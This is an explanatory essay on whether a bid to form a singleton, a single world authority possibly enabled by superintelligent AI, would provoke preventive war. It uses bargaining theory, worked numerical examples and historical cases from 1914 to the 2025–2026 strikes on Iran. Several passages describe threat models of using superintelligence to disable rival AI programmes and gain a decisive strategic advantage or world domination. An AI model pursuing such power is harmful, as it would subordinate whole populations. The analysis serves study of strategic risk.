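# The risk of war in forming a single world authority

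## What a singleton is and why forming one could cause a war

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) to describe possible long-run futures for humanity. No such order has ever existed. Some writers on international politics and artificial intelligence (AI) think that advanced AI could give one state or private group enough power to establish a singleton, and that other states might go to war to prevent it.

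Bostrom gives the agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A state with the world's largest economy and strongest army is therefore not a singleton while another state can still destroy its cities. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify either if independent space colonies were within reach of it.

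### The range of possible singletons

The definition leaves open what kind of agency a singleton is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), if the machine were powerful enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent.

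Some of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. Suppose that a moral code tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people follow it and can detect and punish cheating, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share fundamentally the same values. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a looser test that fits these cases well. Under that test, humanity must behave "roughly like a coherent agent".

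A singleton could therefore take many forms besides an empire. Its members could pursue their own separate goals and elect the people who govern them, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A singleton could also be a superintelligent machine that only keeps the peace and is barely noticed in daily life. According to Bostrom, all types of singleton, including world government in the ordinary sense, share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everybody would gain from a joint policy that nobody can safely adopt alone.

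That ability is the main reason for wanting a singleton. Arms races waste resources even when no war follows, and Bostrom thinks that with future weapons they could end in extinction. He also worries about a scramble to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared, and about a state or elite group that gains a technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous wealth, which an authority set up beforehand might prevent. The fear is that the authority could turn bad with no outside societies to correct it. When a state is badly run today, it falls behind its competitors and loses people to emigration, other states may intervene, and better-run societies give its reformers a model. Philosophers had similar worries about world government long before anyone connected it with AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to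 Immanuel Kant the argument that it would sink into tyranny, and to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz the point that resistance to it might produce endless civil wars. Michael Walzer objects that it would flatten distinct cultures into one. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of a forum much concerned with AI, says a singleton would end arms races but also end any choice between ruling systems.

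Scholars disagree about what Kant meant to condemn when he wrote of a "soulless despotism". *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* reports Pauline Kleingeld's view that he opposed only the violent formation of a world state. The article rejects her reading, partly because a violent origin does not by itself make a state despotic, and Kant conceded that civil society usually began in violence. Whoever is right about Kant, objecting to a world state's violent formation is different from objecting to its despotism. A person might welcome life under a well-run world authority and still think that nobody could set one up without killing a great many people.

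### How one party could bring in the rest

How many people would die depends largely on how the rising power deals with its rivals. The simplest way to form a singleton is conquest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the first possessor of superintelligence using it to shut down all other AI programmes by force. A threat could replace the fighting if the rivals believed that the leader could disable them and gave in. The same paper reports a milder scheme that some advocates of a race for superintelligence favour. The leader promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of its AI if the others accept limits on proliferation and common safety norms. It is doubtful how far this counts as agreement, since the leader could also impose these terms.

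A leader may also attack a rival that is catching up, in order to stay ahead. This would be a preventive war, which a state begins because fighting now looks better than fighting or yielding later from a weaker position. People often confuse preventive war with preemption. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes them by motive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its enemy is about to attack and it wants to strike first, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. A state attacks preventively when it faces a less immediate danger, usually an expected shift in the military balance, and wants to fight sooner rather than later. The study's classic example is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. The raid was a single strike, not a war, but the term "preventive attack" covers any forcible act with this motive, including sabotage and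 cyberattack. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence, but usually does not accept preventive ones.

Both the leader and the states behind it can have a motive for preventive war. The leader wants to keep its lead, while a trailing state wants to stop the leader before the gap becomes permanent. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines this risk as states approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of preventive war to be low, but thought a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This usefully challenges the common assumption that the trailing state always attacks first, though it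 is an informed opinion, based on reasoning through three scenarios, about something that has never happened.

One party could also outgrow all the others, until its wealth and technology so far exceed theirs that their resistance no longer matters. This could perhaps happen peacefully, but Bostrom expects an agency with a decisive lead in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), to be able to use that lead to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its security depends. The absence of an attack may matter little to states held back in this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes a national race for superintelligence, lists the non-violent ways of gaining and using such an advantage as an open research question. One possibility it includes is persuasion and propaganda so effective that no physical attack, cyberattack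 or economic advantage is necessary.

The remaining route to a singleton is consent. Bostrom thinks broad support for one could build gradually if global coordination problems become more pressing and nothing less would solve them. He cites as precedents the League of Nations and the United Nations, which he considers the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. Both grew directly out of world wars, so they are weak evidence that the world could unite without a catastrophe.

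Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. He points to a long trend towards larger social units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organizations. Even if the trend continues, it doesn't show how a singleton would form.

### The argument for expecting a war

Subordination is the condition of a party that can no longer resist or replace the dominant power. Consolidation is the point after which no rival can stop or reverse one party's dominance.

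1. A singleton subordinates outsiders for good.
2. Rivals see this coming.
3. The winner cannot bind itself in advance to treat them well.
4. Rivals can do catastrophic harm before the winner has consolidated its power.

Therefore an attempt to form a singleton risks a catastrophic war.

The claim about permanence has support beyond the definition of a singleton. Bostrom writes only that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges from arising. The claim also fails for some singletons. The citizens of a democratic world republic, for example, could vote their government out, and would not be outsiders in the first place. But the argument still holds if permanence is uncertain, because a government could decide to fight if it thought permanent subordination was likely enough,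 and bad enough, to be worth a war.

It is hard to say whether rivals would see a singleton coming. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of an all-out race in which states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage over its rivals. There are signs of such expectations in Washington. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and quote President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But that slogan is weak evidence that anyone in power expects the winner's advantage to be permanent. Rendall and his co-authors think that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as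 science fiction, and they see no sign yet that China is determined to race towards it.

They expect the danger of preventive war to be greatest if it became evident that a rival's leading systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better ones, which do the same in turn, at a growing pace. Doubt about the threat would then no longer keep other governments from attacking. Misjudgment could also lead to war. Governments can count planes and missiles but have no comparable way to measure AI, so two of them could look at the same situation and each conclude that it would win.

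The difficulty with promises is what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. The guarantee of non-interference in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* is such a promise, and it would be worth having only if something still bound the leader to it after the leader had become too strong to punish. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could help by letting countries make binding commitments that they cannot make today.

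Nuclear weapons are the obvious means of catastrophic harm. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, presents the argument that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can isolate their command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable an entire arsenal by more exotic means would probably miss part of it, perhaps leaving dozens of usable warheads. Other analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts.

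If Fearon is right, the premise about catastrophic harm holds, but the argument as a whole is not necessarily stronger. A state whose warheads would survive an attack can do terrible damage, but having those warheads also gives it less reason to fear subordination and makes waiting less risky. The argument works best for a rival that has a usable arsenal today and expects to lose it soon.

None of this makes war certain, or even probable. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from an ostensibly harmless activity such as training an AI system. They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve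 complete world domination.

The argument does not apply in two cases. In the first case, the leader's advantage grows so fast that rivals notice too late, or becomes so large that they can no longer do serious harm. The worst position for a would-be singleton is a lead large enough to frighten its rivals but too small to protect it from them. In the second case, states genuinely consent to join a common authority as members with a real share in its decisions, so they are not outsiders who must rely on a victor's goodwill.

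Bostrom gave a similar warning in 2005, writing briefly that some ways of creating a singleton have drawbacks and risks of their own, especially if one nation or group tries to do it by force while its opponents still have significant power. He added that trying to prevent a singleton could also have drawbacks and risks. A state might start a preventive war against another that seems to be seeking supremacy, and it may have misread what the other was doing. Even if the effort to prevent a singleton succeeded, arms races and other coordination problems would remain. A reader commenting on *Singletons Rule OK*, a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, took him to believe that superintelligence would bring either one dominant group or a high likelihood of total war. The reader, who was terrified of absolute power in anyone's hands, gave no argument for that forecast. But if the forecast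 is correct, blocking every bid for supremacy would not keep the peace either.

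## Why a state facing permanent subordination may fight now

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept by agreeing to the final terms before fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. Explaining why a government might expect to gain from fighting is easier than explaining why two governments that both know war is destructive fail to reach a deal that would leave each better off.

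His example is two players who have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, minus the $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The same reasoning applies to unequal opponents. If one state would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides a and b as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever the first state's share is between p − a and p + b. A weak state should therefore accept a bad bargain rather than fight. The more war would cost, the wider the range of deals that both sides prefer to it.

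Fearon finds three logically sound answers to the puzzle. One is private information. A government knows more than outsiders do about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and it has reason to exaggerate both when it bargains. If both players were sure of winning, each would refuse less than $80, so no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Talking does not always correct such mistakes, because a weak state can boast too, and a state that reveals how it plans to win may spoil the plan. Another answer is the commitment problem, which makes a rising power's promises hard to trust.

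The remaining answer is that some prizes, such as a throne, are indivisible. Fearon finds this less convincing, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, rejects it as a separate answer. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with odds that match each side's chance of winning a war. Each would have the same chance of getting the prize as it would by fighting, without the destruction of a war. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so this is a commitment problem too. Sole supremacy over the world is about as indivisible as a prize can be, and a lottery for it would fail for the same reason, since the loser could still go to war before the winner consolidated its power.

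### How shifting power undermines a deal

Suppose one state is growing stronger relative to another. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has reason to offer generous terms for the present and the future. The declining state would accept them if it could rely on them. But once the balance has shifted, the rising state can demand more, and the declining state will have to give way or fight a war it will probably lose. Both states can foresee this, so the declining state cannot rely on the promise of future generosity.

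A declining state can have reason to fight even without hatred or misjudgment. In Fearon's model, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and agree on who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, which might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans but would have had no reason to keep the promise once Austria was too weak to object.

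The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept increased demands, its bargaining position would not get worse, and it would have no need to fight now. But its threat to fight later is not credible, because by then giving in will be less bad than fighting.

In Powell's general account of why bargaining breaks down, the side that is temporarily stronger can fight to lock in an expected share of all future benefits. To prevent war, the weaker side must offer at least as much. It can concede only so much at once, so it must promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to break the promise. War follows if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks. A state that does not strike first gives its opponent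 the chance to do so, and when striking first is a large advantage, this amounts to a sudden shift in power.

Some wars against rising states have no preventive motive. *Preventive War* (2011), by the political scientist Jack Levy, defines prevention narrowly, as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in relative military power. Other writers include wars to protect a state's prestige or to rescue a collapsing international order, which Levy thinks puts too many different causes under one name. The rival need not be about to overtake its attacker. It may be enough that the rival will cross a threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons, that would weaken the stronger state's position in later bargaining. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), also separates the preventive motive from greed. The spoils of victory can be a powerful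 incentive for war, but they would tempt a state just as much if its power were not declining.

Levy treats prevention as a motive for war rather than a type of war, because most wars have several causes and he can think of none in which this motive was sufficient by itself. Fearon similarly thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war on its own. If they are right, the prospect of a singleton would make other quarrels between great powers more dangerous, and a war might well begin over one of them.

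### The argument in numbers

A hypothetical example illustrates the commitment problem. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in every period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a benefit due next period at nine tenths of the same benefit today. The whole stream is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the declining state fights, it wins the whole stream with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, and the war reduces its payoff by 2 either way. Its expected payoff from fighting is 10p − 2.

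Suppose the two states are evenly matched today, so that p is 0.5 and fighting is worth 3. Next period p will fall to 0 and stay there. The rising state can then take the whole prize in every later period, and its rival will let it, because resistance would cost 2 and achieve nothing. To prevent a war, the rising state can offer at most all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Since 3 is more than 1, the declining state fights, and it would do so at any cost of war below 4.

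The war is still wasteful, because a binding agreement could leave both states better off. Suppose the rising state could bind itself to leave its rival a share g of the prize in every later period. Those shares would be worth 9g today, so peace would be worth 1 + 9g to the rival, which reaches 3 when g is about 0.22. A binding guarantee of a little over a fifth of the prize would therefore keep the peace. The rising state would get 7 from this deal, but only 3 from a war if it too lost 2 by fighting. However, the offer can prevent war only if something enforces it.

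This calculation gives the rising state all the bargaining power once it is strong. Powell's condition is more favourable to peace because it assumes the rising state concedes as much as it ever would to avoid fighting. Even an overwhelmingly strong state would rather concede something than fight a costly war. If a later war would cost it 2, it might concede up to 2 in total, which is worth 1.8 today. Peace could then be worth as much as 2.8 to the declining state, just below the 3 it expects from fighting now. Under this condition, it would fight only if war cost it less than 2.2. The declining state still fights in this example, but by a small margin, and the result depends on how much harm it could still do after its decline.

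### Why the speed of decline matters

A gradual decline gives a different result. Suppose that p falls in the next period by a smaller amount, d. The declining state will still have some chance of winning a war, so the rising state will have to go on buying it off with at least what fighting would then be worth. Peace holds if all of today's prize, plus nine tenths of the value of fighting next period, is at least as good as fighting now:

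1 + 0.9 × (10(p − d) − 2) ≥ 10p − 2

This simplifies to p + 9d ≤ 1.2. At p = 0.5, the declining state tolerates a drop in p of up to about 0.078 in one period. Below p = 0.3, it tolerates any drop, even to zero, because fighting is worth less than 1 and receiving today's prize is enough to keep it from fighting.

A state that declines as fast as it will tolerate goes from equality to helplessness in four steps:

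| Period | Chance of winning a war | Value of fighting | Share of the prize in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 onwards | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |

The declining state takes the whole prize for three periods, two fifths of it in the fourth, and nothing after that. Valued from the first period, those shares are worth 3 in total, the same as fighting. The state would never do better by going to war, though it would have fought if the same loss had come in a single step. So the absence of war is no sign that a subordinated state has consented or that the winner is treating it well.

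Few rising powers would concede so much as they rise. If this one would give up at most half of the prize in any period, the largest drop its rival would tolerate at p = 0.5 shrinks from 0.078 to 0.022.

Powell describes a related result by Fearon on territorial disputes. Land is often a source of military strength, so a state that gives some up can expect further demands. Even so, no war occurs if military strength changes smoothly with territory. The stronger state takes one slice at a time, and each slice leaves the other state indifferent between yielding and fighting. War becomes possible when a slice contains a feature, such as a mountain pass, that causes a sudden jump in strength. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, the jump has to be fairly large. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the pass would have to raise its new owner's chance of winning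 by about 25 percentage points to make war certain.

Rapid decline also leaves a state less time to try alternatives to war. Levy points out that a state declining slowly can arm, look for allies or seek an accommodation with its rival. He also suggests that leaders who cannot tell how far the decline will go may treat its speed as a clue.

Ordinary economic growth seldom produces shifts in power that are both large and fast. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls such shifts "exceedingly rare". This is reassuring about the usual rise and fall of national economies, but it is little guide to the effects of a new technology. Advanced AI poses this danger only if it can cause a shift that is both large and fast. Burdette and Demelash assume rapid progress towards AGI and consider its political consequences, so their work is not evidence that the shift would be fast enough.

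### How well the assumptions hold

A ruling faction's interests can differ from those of its country. Powell considers a faction that expects victory in war to help it stay in power. It may choose to fight even when the country as a whole would do better from a settlement, because the opponents who might replace it cannot promise to compensate it for its losses. A ruling party that expected a foreign singleton to remove it might likewise fight to keep its position, even if many citizens would live much as before under the singleton.

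Rulers can also be less willing to fight than their country's long-term interest would suggest. Levy notes that leaders face the political consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, and he thinks elections may shorten their time horizons further. A small change in patience can reverse the result. With a discount factor of 0.8, the whole stream is worth 5 and fighting at even odds is worth only 0.5, so a leader would take today's prize and leave the decline to successors.

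The numerical example also assumes that both sides know what is coming, but a declining state does not need certainty to attack. Suppose that p may fall to 0 next period but will otherwise stay at 0.5, and that if it stays, peace will be worth the same as fighting. The state attacks if it puts the chance of the fall above roughly 26 percent. If it would instead receive half the prize for good, worth 5, when p does not fall, the threshold rises to about 56 percent. Nobody could measure such probabilities for real states closely enough to use these thresholds. *War Is in the Error Term* makes a more basic objection, that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. If so, a government could learn only that it was in danger, even from a correct account of the commitment problem.

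Perhaps the most doubtful assumption in the example is that victory ends the decline and secures the prize for ever. Levy observes that if the target of a preventive strike can rebuild within a few years, the benefits may be too short-lived to justify the risk. If victory gave the declining state the whole prize for only a limited time, after which it lost everything, it would have to hold the prize for at least nine periods for fighting to be worth more than the 1 it could have had in peace. A state that could only delay its rival's programme might therefore do better to submit.

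Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the usual versions of the commitment problem explain why a war would start, but not how fighting could solve the problem unless one side destroys the other. If limited fighting leaves the rising state able to rise again, both sides face the same problem with less to share. A war over a singleton might therefore be hard to stop early.

According to Levy, a preventive war is less likely when there are several great powers than when two dominate. With several, a declining state has a better chance of finding allies, and a state that exhausts itself in a war risks being attacked by a third. A bid for world supremacy should make allies easier to find, since it threatens everyone outside it. Those allies could slow the shift in power enough to make war unnecessary, but they could also make war now more attractive by improving the odds of winning. Each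 outsider also has some reason to hold back, in the hope that another will stop the leader.

The declining state might instead try to keep up on its own. Powell points out that most models of war leave out the cost of arming, and that a state may attack because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In the numerical example, an equal division of the prize is worth 5 to each side. If a permanent arms race made each side spend 0.2 of the prize in every period, peace would be worth 3 to each, the same as war at even odds. Any higher spending would make war the better choice, even though neither side was declining.

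The last difficulty is that leaders may not weigh their state's survival as they would a sum of money. Fearon assumes that leaders are neutral towards risk or dislike it, as most people do when they prefer $50 to an even chance of $100. But Levy cites psychological research finding that people often take large risks to avoid losses. A government might also see no value in anything it held only with a master's permission, and then no guarantee would satisfy it. But a government that cares so much about survival also has to consider the harm a war would do, and Levy recalls that Bismarck likened preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Subordinated people are still alive, and a nuclear war could destroy far more than a state would lose by yielding. In the example, the declining state gives in once war costs it more than 4.

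### Why a singleton is the limiting case

Most rising powers can expect to suffer later if they break their word to the states they overtake, because they may need those states as allies or trading partners and may one day decline themselves. Fearon describes a situation in which this restraint fails. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often deter cheating by threatening to punish it later, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't punish the other.

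Fearon uses the gunslingers to explain preemptive attack, but the point about elimination also applies to a singleton. A singleton eliminates its rivals as independent powers even if it harms none of their people. Since it can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, the others could never renegotiate.

Levy expects a permanent shift in power to be more likely than a temporary one to provoke a preventive response. If the declining state got nothing for two periods and was then certain to recover its even chance of winning a war, waiting would be worth about 3.2, enough to keep the peace. With a third period of waiting, the value would fall just below 3, which would be too little, and under a singleton the state would never recover that chance.

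The winner would also have little reason to make concessions. In the calculation based on Powell's condition, peace was worth up to 2.8 because the rising state would concede something to avoid a later war. A party that can no longer resist could not do the winner much harm in such a war, so the concession disappears and peace is again worth at most 1.

This matters most when war would be very destructive. Powell's model implies that no shift in power could make a very patient state start a war that would destroy half of the prize or more. But this limit assumes that both sides would suffer from a later war as well as an earlier one. If the winner could crush resistance without loss, the limit would not apply. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole stream is worth 100. At even odds, a war that destroyed nine tenths of it would still be worth 5, against 1 for peace. This calculation leaves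 out every result of war that is worse than losing the prize, and a nuclear war would have many. Still, it shows how permanence could lead a government that cared about distant generations to accept a war that a more short-sighted one would refuse.

In all these calculations, the winner takes everything it can, but a real winner might take less. A state confident that the winner would be decent enough to leave it a fifth of the prize would have nearly as much reason to stay at peace as a state with a binding guarantee of that share. A ruler of the whole world might find a fifth easy to give up. But the other states would have to judge whether the winner would be generous before it was secure, while it still had every reason to appear so.

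Fearon mentions one remedy that does not rely on promises. A rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, so that the dangerous shift never happens. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory sometimes allowed the others matching gains, as an example. In the numerical example, keeping p from falling below about 0.42 next period would be enough to prevent an attack in this one, provided the declining state also received all of today's prize. A state that wanted to become a singleton could not use this remedy for long without giving up its aim or admitting its rivals as partners, because it would have to leave them strong enough to resist later.

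## How threatened powers have responded in the past

No government has ever faced permanent subordination to a world authority, but many have faced a rival that was growing strong enough to dominate them. Some attacked while they still could. Others tried balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to keep a stronger power from dominating. Others gave in, occasionally on good terms. Governments often tried more than one of these responses, so any classification of the cases is rough.

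### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

By 1914 Russia's economy was growing fast, and its government was starting a large rearmament programme that it expected to finish in about 1917. New railways would bring Russia's army to the frontier sooner, which alarmed German planners because they were counting on defeating France before Russia was ready. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany's enemies would be too strong for it in two or three years. According to Jagow, Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who was chancellor when the war began, admitted in 1918 that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense".

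Scholars dispute how far this fear drove German policy. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), treats it as the main motive. He argues that German leaders wanted a major war by 1914 because they expected Germany to decline, and that they steered the July crisis towards one. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (first published in German in 1961), instead attributed German policy to ambition for world power. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility for the war among Europe's governments.

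Jagow's and Bethmann's testimony about fear is also weaker than it looks, because they gave it after the war had begun, when self-defence was a better excuse than ambition. The fear was also old, and it had not led to war before. German generals had urged a preventive war against Russia in 1887, and Moltke had called for war in 1912, but the government held back both times. In 1914 there was also a crisis in which Austria, Germany's one reliable ally among the great powers, wanted to fight Serbia.

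By 1941 Japan was growing weaker relative to the United States. Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 percent. Japan's fleet was roughly 70 percent as strong as the American one in 1941, and its planners expected that to fall to about 30 percent by 1944. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, leaving Japan with reserves for about two years. At a conference that November, Prime Minister Tojo Hideki warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within a few years if it just waited.

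Few of the Japanese leaders who chose war expected to defeat the United States outright. They hoped to seize the oilfields of South-East Asia, hold a defensive ring of islands and wear the Americans down until they accepted a settlement. Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral behind the attack on Pearl Harbor, had no confidence that Japan could keep winning for more than about a year. In the bargaining model, a state with such poor odds usually does better to accept the terms it can get without fighting. Japan's leaders may have gambled to avoid a loss, as people do in the psychological research that Levy cites.

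Japan was partly responsible for its predicament, since it could probably have had its oil back by giving up its conquests in China and Indochina. Still, the embargo shows the risk a leading power takes when it tries to hold a rival down without fighting. The United States meant to restrain Japan, but the embargo also gave Japan a reason to go to war before its oil ran out.

### The decisions not to attack China

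Twice in the 1960s, a superpower considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried that China would get the bomb and seriously considered using force. His options included using tactical nuclear weapons and having Taiwan send saboteurs to the mainland.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, uses declassified records to reconstruct how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the military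 balance. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Fuhrmann adds that officials thought the military drawbacks of an attack too great.

The Soviet Union faced a harder target in 1969. China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb and built a small arsenal, and in March the two countries' troops fought on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Fuhrmann thinks Soviet leaders seriously considered such a strike. They may also have wanted the rumour to reach Beijing, which agreed to border talks that autumn. If the threat was mainly a means of pressure, the fact that the Soviet Union did not attack is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

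These decisions are only partly encouraging, because China was much weaker than either superpower and neither expected to end up under Chinese rule. A government that did expect to be ruled by a rival would have accepted more risk to prevent it. Kennedy's fears also proved exaggerated. The United States lived with a nuclear-armed China, and within a decade of China's first test President Richard Nixon went to Beijing to seek better relations. If Kennedy had attacked, Americans might still believe that the attack had saved them from disaster.

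### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The spread of nuclear weapons offers a larger set of cases, because acquiring a bomb is the kind of sudden gain in power that could provoke a preventive attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In its statistical tests, such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target state's government was highly authoritarian, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

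The result for violent conflict is about 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they repeated the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculation, but the whole dataset still depends on a judgment about which cases should count as "seriously considered".

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear facilities. But Fuhrmann's survey of the cases contains several apparent counterexamples. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Officials in New Delhi had feared condemnation abroad. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback",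 and Israel then bombed it alone.

The two findings may be compatible, because the dataset groups attacks that a state carried out with attacks that it only considered. Fear of the consequences could do a good deal to stop a government from launching an attack, even if it does little to stop it from considering one. If so, signs of planning would be a poor guide to whether a state was about to attack over a singleton.

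Even so, attacks were uncommon. Fuhrmann, writing before the strikes on Iran, counted more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way, as when the Allies bombed a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, or when Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s. He describes only two as "bolt from the blue" attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on the Syrian reactor. The Osirak raid killed eleven people. Neither raid led to a war, but both targets were easy, since Iraq and Syria each depended on a single main facility and neither was close to having a bomb.

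Other cases could have gone much worse. Fuhrmann thinks an attack on Kahuta might well have led to war between India and Pakistan. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants, and William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that officials were "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. A diplomatic agreement ended that crisis for a time. Both governments had preferred a deal to war, but the agreement did not hold, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

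It is also unclear how much the Osirak raid achieved. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann cite several sceptics, including Dan Reiter and Richard Betts, who called belief in its success "the Osirak fallacy". A raid on a visible target can lead a country to hide its later work. After losing the reactor, Iraq put more effort into enriching uranium secretly. American bombers missed some of its nuclear sites in 1991, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

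### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign, which lasted twelve days. The campaign's effect is unusually well documented, though much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that US agencies thought before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year. By these estimates, the campaign added roughly six months to the time Iran would need to build a weapon. Iran denies wanting one, and the US agencies believe that it stopped work on a warhead in 2003.

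The strikes did severe physical damage. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* judges that they probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 operating centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They also destroyed its only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. But a stockpile of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium seems to have survived, much of it trapped beneath the bombed site at Isfahan. With further enrichment, it would be enough for nine or ten bombs. Some of the nearly 4,000 centrifuges that were not running when the bombs fell may also still be usable.

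A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. President Donald Trump started it partly to keep Iran from getting a bomb. The United States and Iran agreed a truce on 7 April. In early May the US estimate was unchanged, perhaps because the American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces and few accessible nuclear targets remained. The true delay could be longer because Israel has killed a number of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that practical know-how can be destroyed even if knowledge cannot.

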